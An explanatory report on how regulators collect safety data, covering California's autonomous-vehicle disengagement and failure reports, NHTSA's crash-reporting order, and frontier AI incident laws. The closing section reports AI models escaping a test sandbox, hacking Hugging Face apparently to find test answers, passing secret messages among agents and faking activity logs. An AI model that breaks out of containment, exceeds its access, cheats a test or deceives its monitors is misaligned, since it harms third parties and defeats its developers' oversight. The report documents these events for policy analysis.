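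These totals left out much of the industry's activity, because companies did not have to report tests in other states, on private roads or in simulation. Aurora, a start-up, drove only 13,429 autonomous miles on public roads in 2019 while running more than 750,000 simulated tests a day. The rule also excluded driver-assistance systems, since it began at Level 3 on the scale of SAE International, an engineering body. At Level 3 the system drives, but a person must be ready to take over when asked. At Level 4 it needs nobody to take over within its operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions it was designed for. Tesla developed its system mainly with data from customers' cars, and for 2019 it reported only one 12-mile drive around its headquarters, with no disengagements.

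The largest omission was commercial service. Companies had to report disengagements only for driving under a testing permit, but they need a deployment permit to operate commercially. The reports therefore left out driverless services that were mature enough for paying customers.

### How a better score can mean a worse test

Suppose two companies each test the same software over 100,000 miles, and each car meets 20 situations in which a driver might reasonably take over or wait. One company employs a cautious driver and the other a permissive one. Suppose also that taking over removes the danger, while each situation left to the car carries a 2% risk of a crash.

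| | Cautious driver | Permissive driver |
|---|---|---|
| Miles driven | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Doubtful situations | 20 | 20 |
| Times the driver takes over | 20 | 4 |
| Miles per disengagement | 5,000 | 25,000 |
| Situations left to the car | 0 | 16 |
| Expected crashes | 0 | 16 × 0.02 = 0.32 |

The permissive company scores five times better with identical software, but its test is more dangerous. The chance of at least one crash in 16 such situations is about 28%, so it will probably finish the year with the better score and no crash. The cautious company could also double its score to 10,000, without changing its software, by driving another 100,000 miles on empty roads and meeting no doubtful situations.

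Philip Koopman, an automated-vehicle safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, made both points in 2020 on his blog, Safe Autonomy. He contrasted circling an empty block at four in the morning with crossing Pittsburgh's 446 bridges in a blizzard. He added that progress can increase the number of disengagements, for example when a company starts driving in the rain or trains its drivers to intervene sooner.

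Koopman also imagined a test car running a red light late at night. The driver knows the employer wants good numbers, sees no cross traffic and does not take over. In another example, a company reruns each takeover in simulation and reports it only if the car would have hit something. This sensibly excludes cases where the car would have missed a pedestrian by 20 feet, but it also excludes cases where it would have missed by an inch. Koopman did not accuse anyone of doing these things on purpose, but he expected competition for funding to repeatedly bias borderline decisions in the same direction. He wanted California to stop requiring the reports and instead collect measures of how safely companies test, such as crashes, though he conceded that good measures would be hard to devise.

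### What the companies complained about

The companies with the best figures also disliked the metric. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, averaged 13,219 miles per disengagement in 2019, and Cruise, which General Motors backed, averaged 12,221. Waymo responded on Twitter that the metric gave no "relevant insights" into what its system could do. Kyle Vogt, Cruise's co-founder and chief technology officer, called it a "myth" that disengagements show whether a car is ready for commercial use.

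In the post that Jalopnik's *Cruise CTO Says Safety Reporting For Self-Driving Cars Is Broken* described, Vogt wrote that companies keep disengagements down by choosing the routes for demonstration rides carefully, avoiding areas with cyclists and pedestrians, and limiting the manoeuvres that the car attempts. This is the most direct evidence that the measure changed what companies did, since it comes from someone inside the industry. But Vogt had an interest in making this argument, because Cruise did all its Californian testing in San Francisco and its score would look better if readers gave credit for difficult streets. He was also writing mainly about demonstrations, which may not resemble a company's testing during the rest of the year.

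Chris Urmson, Aurora's chief executive and a former head of Google's self-driving team, described an "odd incentive". Test drivers who know that their disengagements are being counted feel pressure when they should be thinking only about the road, as in the worked example.

Jim McPherson, a lawyer who specialises in automated driving, told Claims Journal that some of the objections were valid but that others "come across as disingenuous". The companies complained that a bare number lacked context, but the rule already required them to describe the circumstances of each disengagement, and he thought their descriptions were inadequate.

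### One rule, several ways of counting

In November 2017 someone in San Francisco wrote on Twitter that a Cruise car named Pickle had run a red light. Jalopnik's *California's Autonomous Car Reports Are The Best In The Country* followed up on the case. Cruise said that the light had changed from yellow to red as the car was going over the crosswalk, and that the test driver had then taken control and driven through the intersection to avoid blocking it. The annual report listed four Cruise disengagements for that month, but not Pickle's. Cruise explained that it had to report a takeover only if it was needed for immediate safety or followed a system failure, and that neither applied in this case.

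Jalopnik's reporter thought the event plainly qualified, but the rule's wording supports either reading. A car blocking a crosswalk is a mild hazard, and whether safety "required" the driver to act at once is a matter of judgment. The rule left that judgment to the company, which had an interest in reporting few disengagements.

A larger discrepancy involved Cruise, which reported six "qualifying disengagements" over nearly 2,300 miles in San Francisco in November 2016 and would not explain what "qualifying" meant. A person involved in the testing told The Information, a technology publication, that a single car normally had four or five safety-related disengagements every couple of hours, within several dozen miles. Even at four per 50 miles, 2,300 miles would have produced about 184. The source was anonymous, and Cruise's report covered only what the company called "planned tests", so the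 two figures may describe different driving, but nobody outside the company could tell whether they did.

Nissan left out disengagements at the start and end of a drive, while the chipmaker Nvidia included them. Apple reported about one mile per disengagement in 2018 and about 118 in 2019, when it also drove far fewer miles. Better software alone seems unlikely to explain a hundredfold improvement in a year.

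More informative written descriptions might have let outsiders correct for such differences. Ward (2024), in *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles*, collected the 6,584 disengagements that 21 manufacturers reported for 2023 and found only 312 different descriptions. Each manufacturer generally had its own template. Ward grouped the descriptions by vocabulary with a clustering algorithm and traced 1,926 of the events to incorrect predictions that led the car to plan a poor movement. Because the descriptions were so formulaic, a count like this partly reflects which company filed most often and how it worded its reports.

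Earlier studies that Ward reviews had the same problem. Researchers who tried to turn the reports up to 2022 into virtual test scenarios found that many had too little detail to reconstruct what had happened. Another study criticised the wording of the rule. A third found that systems were less likely to disengage on streets than on freeways, whereas Claims Journal reported that people typically had to intervene less on highways. The reports did not give mileage for each type of road, so the question could not be settled from them.

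### What the reports were good for

Despite their faults, the reports gave the public yearly information that for a long time no other source in the United States provided. Claims Journal called them the only standardised measure of the technology available to the public. Arizona and Florida had become centres for testing partly because they did not require such disclosure. Automotive Testing Technology International reported in 2018 that Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, said the disengagement and crash reports let ordinary people see how well self-driving cars were working. The group used the disengagement reports to argue that the cars still needed a human driver. Jalopnik could question Cruise about Pickle's missing takeover only because the list that omitted it was public.

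The reports also recorded problems before anyone was hurt. One of the studies in Ward's review, which used data up to January 2017, found about one accident for every 178 disengagements. Many of those disengagements were surely harmless, but crashes alone would have given a regulator far fewer events to learn from. The field showing who initiated each disengagement was also useful. Data up to 2019 showed that the systems initiated disengagements less often as companies accumulated miles, while drivers kept taking over at a high rate. The researchers attributed the drivers' behaviour to a lack of trust in the technology. Another study found that test drivers initiated 80% of disengagements, either because a manoeuvre made them uncomfortable or as a precaution.

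A disengagement rate could be a reasonable leading indicator when tracking one company whose routes and instructions to drivers stayed the same, but it was useless for ranking companies. In 2020, Pete Kelly of the research firm LMC Automotive suggested that policymakers specify when a test driver should take over and require fuller descriptions of what the car was doing. California eventually chose to replace the disengagement reports with different measures.

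### Why the DMV dropped them

The DMV began the revision with a draft in April 2025. California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* records many written comments and a public hearing in San Francisco that June, which vehicle makers, consumer and privacy advocates and local transport agencies attended. The draft still included disengagements. According to California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, the industry was "collectively opposed" to expanding disengagement reporting and argued that other measures were more closely connected to safety. The department agreed, and in December 2025 it replaced disengagements with a new category, the system failure.

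Its explanation was that the old section "required reporting any deactivation of autonomous mode, including precautionary or routine interventions", and so offered no meaningful insight into safety. This quoted description is wrong. Section 227.50 required a report only when the technology failed or when safety required an immediate takeover, so routine deactivations were never reportable. The DMV's own press release in February 2026 had been closer to the text, describing disengagements as takeovers because of a technology failure or other concern.

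The department's description fits some of the filings better than it fits the rule. Nvidia did report routine events, and drivers did take over as a precaution, but precautionary takeovers shouldn't be grouped with routine ones. A driver who brakes because the car seems not to have noticed a cyclist is taking a precaution, and may have prevented a crash. If companies were filing too many trivial events and leaving out serious ones, the DMV could have clarified the definition and checked the filings. Koopman and Urmson gave a stronger reason for dropping the measure, which is that counting takeovers discourages them, even when every company follows the definition honestly.

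### What companies report now

California approved the new rules on April 28, 2026. They also opened the state's roads to heavy automated trucks and let the department limit a company's fleet size, area or speed without suspending its whole permit, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). California DMV's *Order to Adopt* contains the rules for testing, and a companion order covers commercial deployment. Besides copies of the crash reports they already send to federal regulators, companies must now submit the following.

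| Event or figure | During testing | During commercial deployment |
|---|---|---|
| System failure | Monthly, for cars with a test driver | Quarterly, Level 3 only |
| Immobilisation | Monthly, for driverless cars | Quarterly, Levels 4 and 5 |
| Miles in autonomous mode | Monthly | Quarterly |
| Hard braking | Monthly | No duty |
| Police notice of a traffic violation | Within 72 hours, or 24 if marked as a priority | Within 72 hours, or 24 if marked as a priority |

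A system failure is a malfunction, in the automated driving system or elsewhere in the vehicle, that prevents the system "from reliably performing" its part of the driving. The definition includes "degraded or inhibited" performance. A company testing with a driver must report each time the driver took over in response to such a failure, giving the time, coordinates precise to roughly ten metres, and a cause from a list that includes software, hardware, weather and the actions of other road users. Companies must submit monthly reports on failures, immobilisations and mileage around the 15th of the following month, and must say so if they have nothing to report.

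An immobilisation happens when a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and a person has to get it moving again. The report shows how long the car was stopped, who or what moved it, and whether it was blocking an emergency vehicle or on railway tracks. It also shows whether several of the company's cars were stuck within 50 metres of one another, which could point to a shared fault in software or communications.

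Braking counts as hard if the car slows by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 miles per hour), decelerating at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more. The company also reports the type of object the system identified as the reason for braking, with "no recognized object" as one of the categories. These reports are due by the 30th of the following month.

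Since July 1, 2026, a police officer who sees an automated car break a traffic law has been able to issue a notice to the manufacturer, which must pass it to the DMV. These notices are the only regular item on the list that starts with a witness outside the company. Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog, notes that the new reports overlap with duties to the federal road-safety regulator.

Reports on failures, immobilisations, mileage and braking during testing become compulsory 120 days after the rules take effect. If the rules took effect on the day they were approved, the reports became compulsory on August 26, 2026. The last disengagement reports covered testing through November 2025, so neither set of regular reports appears to cover the test driving in the roughly nine months between.

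### Does the new category leave less room for judgment?

The new rules clearly improve on the old ones in one respect, because companies must report system failures even if a simulation predicts that the car would have avoided a collision. Monthly reports with exact times and places are also easier to check against other records than an annual list organised by type of road.

The new definition may leave companies more room for interpretation than the old one. They used to have to report any takeover that safety required. Now there must also have been a malfunction, and the driver must have acted in response to it. A car might misjudge where a pedestrian is going and drive too close, even though its sensors and computers are all working as their engineers intended. One company could call the misjudgment degraded performance and report the takeover, while another could decide that nothing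 had malfunctioned. The ban on relying on simulations would not prevent this, because it applies only once there is a failure to report. A narrow reading could exclude many of the 1,926 incorrect predictions that Ward counted for 2023.

In its report for 2017, Cruise listed 105 disengagements in 131,671 miles and stated that none resulted from a failure of the autonomous technology. A company that reasoned that way today might report no system failures. The adopted text gives the DMV some support for a broader reading, since "degraded or inhibited" covers more than outright breakdowns and the list of causes includes weather and other road users. But elsewhere the text treats leaving the operational design domain as separate from a system failure, so it is unclear whether a company must report a takeover in fog that the system was never designed to handle.

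The incentive for drivers has not changed either. If the permissive driver in the worked example leaves 16 situations to the car, 16 fewer takeovers could become reports of system failures. The count of those reports would still omit Koopman's case of a car going through a red light at night.

The other measures partly make up for this. A computer can detect hard braking from the car's motion, so no driver or lawyer has to decide whether it was necessary. But the threshold excludes streets with speed limits below 35 miles per hour, and the measure misses cars that should have braked but didn't. It also gives companies an incentive to make their software brake more gently, which helps when the software reacts to an obstacle that isn't there but is dangerous when the obstacle is real.

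The DMV can also demand information about an incident after a credible report from the public, including one on a publicly accessible platform, so a tweet like the one about Pickle could now lead to an official inquiry. The company would have to make a good-faith effort to answer, and the DMV could suspend its permit if it did not. Police might not have been able to issue a notice in that case, because the officer must confirm that the automated system was engaged, and Cruise said the driver had already taken over.

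Commercial driverless services report more than they did under the old system, which exempted them from disengagement reports. They still do not have to report system failures, because that duty applies only when a person in the car is ready to take over. If a robotaxi's software fails and the car pulls itself safely out of traffic, the fault need not appear in any of the regular reports. The new reporting sections do not require the DMV to publish what it receives. The old section did not either, but the department published the disengagement reports every year.

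## What do crash reports tell regulators about automated driving?

California's copies of crash reports come from a federal scheme. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, has required the reports since 2021. Before then, according to its *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026), it learned of crashes involving automation haphazardly, from the press, the police or companies that chose to tell it. Crashes are less open to dispute than disengagements, but the federal reports don't include mileage, and NHTSA has declined to ask for it.

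### Who must report, and which crashes

The duty to report crashes comes from an NHTSA order, Standing General Order 2021-01, rather than a regulation. The order binds only the companies that NHTSA names and serves with it, currently 106 carmakers, robotaxi and truck developers, and suppliers. Car owners have no duty to report. The order covers automated driving at Level 3 and above, and Level 2 driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while the driver must keep watching the road. A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, capped at about $139 million for a related series of violations.

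NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), the current version, defines a crash as any physical impact between a vehicle and another road user or property that results, or allegedly results, in damage, injury or death. A crash can count even if the company's own vehicle touches nothing. For example, if that vehicle brakes suddenly and the car behind swerves into a cyclist, the crash counts when someone alleges that the braking contributed.

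The system must also have been engaged at some point between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of it. A failed attempt to switch the system on during that time also counts. Without the 30-second window, if a driver took over from a struggling system and hit a wall ten seconds later, the company could say that a human was driving.

The duty to report a crash begins when the company has "notice" of it, which means information from any source and in any form, including vehicle data, news stories, customers' complaints and lawsuits, even if the company hasn't verified it. The deadline runs from notice, and its length depends on the type of system and the severity of the crash. For example, a company that first hears about a death a month after the crash is on time if it reports within five days of hearing.

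| Crash | Automated driving (Levels 3 to 5) | Driver assistance (Level 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Death, trip to hospital, airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist struck | 5 days | 5 days |
| Vehicle towed away | 5 days | No duty |
| Other damage above $1,000 | 15th of next month | No duty |
| Other damage up to $1,000, if the automated vehicle crashed alone or hit something | 15th of next month | No duty |
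| Other damage up to $1,000, if another vehicle hit the automated one | No duty | No duty |

The five-day criteria apply to every vehicle in the crash, so an airbag inflating in the other car is enough to require a five-day report. The $1,000 threshold mostly exempts crashes in which the automated car was standing still when someone bumped into it. If the automated car scrapes a post, the crash is still reportable.

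### What the 2025 amendment removed

This version took effect on June 16, 2025. It introduced the damage threshold and removed a one-day deadline for some reports. Companies no longer have to update their reports at fixed intervals when nothing has changed, or report a crash that another company has already reported unless they have different information. NHTSA also shortened the form and stopped requiring a monthly statement from companies with no crashes to report. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) estimates that the paperwork now takes 19,208 hours a year, down from 31,319, though part of the drop comes from better estimates and from companies having more practice at reporting.

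Most of these cuts look harmless, and having fewer duplicates makes the reports easier to count. But without the monthly statement, outsiders can't tell whether a company that files nothing had no crashes or failed to check. California's new rules, by contrast, require companies to say when they have no failures to report. The damage threshold also changes which crashes are reported, so a fall in reports after June 2025 would not by itself show that crashes had become rarer.

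NHTSA expects about 9,574 reports a year. Of these, 3,704 would be first reports of Level 2 crashes and 5,425 would be first reports of crashes in automated driving, about half of them serious enough for the five-day deadline. The other 445 would be updates.

### What the reports can reveal without mileage

A few similar crashes can point to a defect however far the cars have driven, so investigators don't need a crash rate to suspect one. On May 6, 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into Avride, a company that runs automated cars in Texas. Inside Global Tech (2026) reports that the agency acted after reviewing footage of several incidents and Avride's reports under the order. Each crash raised doubts about the system's competence in changing lanes, responding to vehicles in or entering the lane ahead, or dealing with stationary objects partly blocking the lane.

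NHTSA calls the order an early-warning mechanism, which is fair if the aim is to fix a defect before it causes many more crashes. But crashes are a lagging indicator, and the order misses dangerous behaviour that doesn't end in one. Venable's *The On-Ramp* (2026) reported that in July 2026 NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to developers about a trend of automated vehicles failing to yield to emergency crews and getting in their way. If a robotaxi blocks a fire engine but doesn't crash, the order doesn't require its operator to report it. NHTSA presumably heard of many of these cases through informal channels like those it relied on before 2021.

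### Why NHTSA refused mileage and near misses

In March 2026 NHTSA asked for public comment on continuing the reports for another three years. It received 14 comments, four of them from one person. Most supported the reports but suggested changes to the order, which NHTSA left unchanged.

NHTSA refused to require mileage mainly because the order exists to find defects, not to rate competing technologies. NHTSA said that adding miles travelled would change that focus and increase the reporting burden, and that investigators can request mileage once they have opened a case. It also cited the burden when it refused to add near misses. It had just narrowed the order to the types of crash that had most informed its investigations, and adding new types of event would undo that.

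The objection to reporting near misses has some merit. Companies would have to decide what counts as a near miss, and California's experience with disengagements suggests that their definitions would differ.

The case against requiring mileage is weaker. NHTSA says it reviews crash reports for trends, but a rising count means little while fleets are growing. The agency itself accounts for more people buying and using the technology when it forecasts the number of Level 2 reports. Companies that test or run driverless cars in California already give the state their mileage, so reporting a national total should take them little extra work. Level 2 mileage would be harder to report because carmakers would need to know how far millions of customers drive with the system on.

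The insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, the transport departments of Texas and Virginia, and the association of state motor vehicle administrators commented on what companies should report. NHTSA answered by topic, without saying who made each proposal. It rejected proposals that companies report mileage, near misses, finer categories of operational design domain, and detailed data on traffic signals and congestion. It promised to consider ways of presenting the data that would help the public.

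Consumer Reports (2026) asked NHTSA to limit redactions and to make carmakers look for crashes, but did not ask for mileage. Companies can currently claim confidentiality for the software version, whether the car was within its operational design domain, and the written account of the crash. If a company redacts all three, a reader may learn that a car hit a cyclist but not how, or whether the system was designed for that road.

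Consumer Reports also complained about "notice", citing the National Transportation Safety Board's investigation of two fatal crashes involving BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system. Ford had programs that collected data from its cars to evaluate the system, but it had not designed them to transmit crash data. It learned of the San Antonio crash from a social media post two weeks after it happened, and of the Philadelphia crash a month after it happened, when the board's investigators called. Consumer Reports proposed requiring any manufacturer with the technical ability to monitor its vehicles to identify and report crashes.

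NHTSA replied, correctly, that notice already includes information from any source, not just data sent by the car. This does not answer the objection, because the definition does not require a company to look for information it has not received. If Ford could take a month to hear of a fatal crash, carmakers probably never hear of many less serious ones. The number of Level 2 crashes a company reports therefore depends partly on how well its cars are connected.

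The carmakers' trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), by contrast, wanted NHTSA to drop Level 2 altogether, exclude minor damage and shorten the 30-second window to five seconds. It also argued that the agency had underestimated the work, because a company has to examine every crash it hears about to find the reportable ones. Manufacturers submitted about 18,000 injury, death and property damage claims and notices a year under a separate federal scheme between 2018 and 2022. The concern about workload is reasonable, although many of those cases had nothing to do with driver assistance.

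The alliance also complained that the data lack context because NHTSA does not adjust them for the number of vehicles or miles, but its recommended changes did not include supplying those figures. NHTSA kept Level 2 in the order because it said these reports had informed numerous investigations. It kept the 30-second window to allow for the handover between system and driver, and for drivers who are confused about whether they or the system are in control.

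### The permanent rule has not arrived

The order, issued in April 2025, expires after three years unless NHTSA renews it. The agency has long planned to replace it with a regulation. The law firm Honigman's note *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements for Automated Driving* forecast a proposal in November, before the previous version of the order was due to lapse in April 2026. In May 2026 NHTSA still used the phrase "if a proposed rule is published". According to Venable, the July 2026 federal regulatory agenda listed the rule as ongoing work. NHTSA appears not to have published a proposal by early December.

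In June 2026, NHTSA withdrew a plan from the last days of the Biden administration for a voluntary program of reporting and public disclosure, which could also have provided fuller data. According to Inside Global Tech, companies had suggested that few would join, and safety advocates had thought a voluntary program too weak. NHTSA is still considering how to assess automated driving through repeatable tests. This project would include measures for predicting and tracking safety outcomes, and the Office of Management and Budget lists an initial request for comment planned for October 2026. It is too early to say whether companies would have to supply mileage.

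### Why the counts cannot rank companies

Suppose two companies run robotaxis in the same region, and both report every crash.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes reported | 34 | 11 |
| Miles driven | 10 million | 5 million |
| Crashes per million miles | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| City centre: crashes / million miles | 32 / 8 = 4.0 | 5 / 1 = 5.0 |
| Suburbs: crashes / million miles | 2 / 2 = 1.0 | 6 / 4 = 1.5 |

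Company A has three times as many crashes as Company B, and the federal reports would show only that. Dividing by mileage narrows the gap, but B still looks safer. Yet A has the lower crash rate in both the city centre and the suburbs. Its overall rate is higher only because it does most of its driving where crashes are common. Total mileage is therefore necessary for a fair comparison but not sufficient, and NHTSA is right that a simple scorecard would mislead.

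*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a general error in judging deployed AI, in which people treat monitoring records as if they were designed for comparison. It distinguishes several ways this inference can fail. The recorded event may not represent the ability in question, as when a low number of disengagements is taken as evidence of safe driving. The exposure may be unknown, or the systems may operate in different conditions. Companies may also differ in what they can detect and how they classify it, as Ford's late discoveries show.

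As a remedy, the paper proposes an "evaluation contract", a statement, made before the analysis, of the claim the data should support and the exposure, conditions and comparison to be used. The paper is an argument and contains no new crash rates. It accepts that reports of this kind are valuable for detecting incidents, the use that NHTSA defends.

### Waymo's comparisons with human drivers

Waymo has the mileage data that the public crash reports lack. Lin and colleagues discuss a 2024 study by Kusano and colleagues that compared Waymo's crashes over 7.14 million miles, with no human driver in the car, to benchmarks for human drivers. A larger comparison by Kusano and colleagues, published in 2025 in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, covered 56.7 million miles through January 2025 in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. The study took Waymo's crash data from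 the company's reports under NHTSA's order, and based the human benchmark on police-reported crashes and estimated mileage in the same areas. It adjusted the benchmark for where Waymo's cars drive and for unreported injuries.

Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than expected from the benchmark, and 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections. Crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse were 85% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 39% to 99%. Even the low end would be a large improvement, but the interval is wide because there were few such crashes. The study could not determine whether Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths. Kalra and Paddock calculated in 2016 that it takes hundreds of millions of miles to demonstrate a difference in outcomes this rare.

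The human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a sober and careful driver would be harder to beat. The adjustment for unreported injuries is an estimate. The results come from Waymo's service on surface streets in those cities, so they are weak evidence about its cars on freeways or other companies' cars.

Waymo employees led both studies. Lin and colleagues argue that rigorous comparison would in many cases be impossible without the operator, because only it has the detailed exposure data, but that relying on the operator makes open methods and independent replication more important. Researchers have drawn up a checklist for such studies, called RAVE, which includes matching crashes and mileage by place, road type and operating conditions. Three of its authors, Scanlon, Kusano and Victor, also wrote the 2024 Waymo study, though others came from outside the company. Waymo has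 chosen to release mileage that lets outsiders check its results, but NHTSA's order does not require any other company to do the same.

### Duties in Europe, Britain and the UN rules

Some regulators abroad already require reports of events without a crash. The European Union's Regulation 2022/1426, in force since September 2022, governs the approval of fully automated vehicles. Manufacturers must report on how the vehicles perform in service, including when one drives outside its operational design domain or fails to reach a safe stop when needed, even if there is no collision. The regulation has so far applied to small production runs, which limits how much regulators can learn from it.

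UN rules take effect through the countries that adopt them. Regulation 157, in force since January 2021, covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane. It requires manufacturers to monitor safety-relevant incidents and report critical ones to the authority that approved the car. Its examples include collisions and potential safety gaps. The five-second window that American carmakers wanted comes from Regulation 171, on driver assistance. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation quotes the regulation's requirement that a manufacturer notify the authority of "any safety-critical occurrence the manufacturer becomes aware of". Like NHTSA's definition of notice, this duty depends on what the manufacturer learns.

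On June 24, 2026, the UN forum that writes vehicle rules approved a global regulation on automated driving systems. Drafts of the regulation included monitoring and reporting for vehicles in service. The United States, China, the EU, Japan, Canada and the United Kingdom supported it. It has no legal force in the United States unless NHTSA writes it into American rules, as Inside Global Tech explains. NHTSA welcomed the vote but did not commit to a plan for adopting the regulation.

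Britain's Automated Vehicles Act became law in May 2024, but most of its system depends on later regulations. In 2025, the government was aiming for full implementation in the second half of 2027. The Act requires the government to monitor how authorised vehicles perform on the road and to publish its findings every year. Ministers can require companies to collect and share information for this monitoring, which could include near misses and mileage. The Act leaves which events companies must report, and by when, to the regulations.

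## What must developers of frontier models monitor and report by law?

Before 2025, developers of frontier models had almost no specific legal duty to report failures. The European Union's rules began to apply in August 2025, and California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws that require developers to report incidents (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). In most cases these duties begin only after somebody has been seriously hurt. Only the EU has detailed rules on monitoring a model after release, and those are in a voluntary code.

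### California's four kinds of incident

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026 (text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025). It covers "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. They must report four kinds of critical safety incident.

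| Critical safety incident | Must harm have occurred? |
|---|---|
| Someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights without authorisation | Yes, death or bodily injury |
| A catastrophic risk materialises | Yes, apparently on a catastrophic scale |
| The developer loses control of a model | Yes, death or bodily injury |
| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | No, but the behaviour must show a materially greater catastrophic risk |

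The weights are the numbers, adjusted in training, that determine how a model responds. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. Deception doesn't count if it happens during an evaluation designed to elicit it.

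A thief could therefore copy a model's weights, and the developer would not have to report the theft until someone was injured. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) describes property damage as also triggering the duty to report, but that wording comes from the Act's separate chapter on whistleblowers.

A developer must report an incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report must give the date, why the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. It does not have to include any measure of exposure. Developers may amend a report when they learn more, whereas American device manufacturers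 must send a supplement.

As with NHTSA's crash order, the reporting deadline depends on what the company finds out, and SB 53 contains no general duty to look for incidents. However, it requires large developers (annual revenue above $500 million) to publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. A company must therefore monitor its models if it commits to doing so in its framework, but it decides what to commit to.

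Large developers must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. This duty covers models that the public has never used. A large developer that fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the Attorney General can seek the penalty. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the penalty section doesn't cover them.

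Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from California's public records law. From January 1, 2027, the office must send the legislature and governor an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information on the incidents it has reviewed. CalMatters pointed out that readers will not be able to tell which models were involved. It also quoted Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, a lead author of the state report that shaped the law, who expects the law's effect to depend heavily on enforcement and resources.

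### Has anyone filed a report?

No public count of reports appears to exist. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the official page that links to the reporting portal, gives no figures. At a hearing on August 10, 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying", according to Mission Local.

That hearing followed the law's first prominent test. OpenAI had been measuring how well its models could hack with their safety filters switched off, in a test environment that was supposed to have no internet access. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the models found a previously unknown software flaw, got online and broke into the AI company Hugging Face, apparently looking for the answers to the hacking test. Hugging Face detected and stopped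 the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to its own testing.

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told the hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so three of the four categories clearly did not apply. The deception category is harder to rule out. KQED says the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI ran, but the exclusion covers only evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer, and this one measured hacking.

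In late August the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an investigation that found OpenAI's agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. That looks like deception aimed at the developer's monitoring. Whether it demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk" is a matter of judgment, and the statute gives no test for it. Snow testified before the investigation came out. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover those cases either. The public knows of all these events because companies or victims chose to disclose them or journalists found out.

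### Europe's rules for the most capable models

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Providers of these models must assess and reduce systemic risks, and track, document and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

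*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) lists four parts of an enforceable reporting duty: a body to report to, a trigger, a deadline and a penalty. Article 55 of the EU AI Act sets no fixed deadline; providers must report "without undue delay". Ten of the 20 jurisdictions studied have no reporting duty of their own.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets deadlines for companies that sign it. Under Measure 3.5, signatories monitor their models after release for information relevant to systemic risk, including the models' capabilities, tendencies and effects. The measure suggests methods such as collecting users' feedback and analysing logs in ways that protect privacy. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) note in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that the Code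 doesn't specify how to analyse the data, so two companies could both comply and still produce figures that can't be compared.

According to *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025), signatories must explain the chain of events after a serious incident, the harm, the model's role and the root cause, and include any patterns their monitoring has revealed. They keep the records for five years. The table compares the Code's deadlines with those for high-risk systems in Article 73 of the AI Act, which *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) discusses.

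| What has happened | Code of Practice, for general-purpose models | Article 73, for high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | No separate deadline |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm | 15 days | 15 days |

The two sets of rules are easy to confuse because their deadlines are similar. Under Article 55 and the Code, the company that makes the underlying model reports to the AI Office. Articles 72 and 73 cover systems that the Act classes as high-risk because of their use, for example in hiring or education. Article 72 requires providers to monitor a system's performance throughout its life, and Article 73 requires them to report incidents, generally to national authorities. Since the 2026 amendments, providers of some high-risk systems directly supervised by the AI Office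 report to that office instead, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*.

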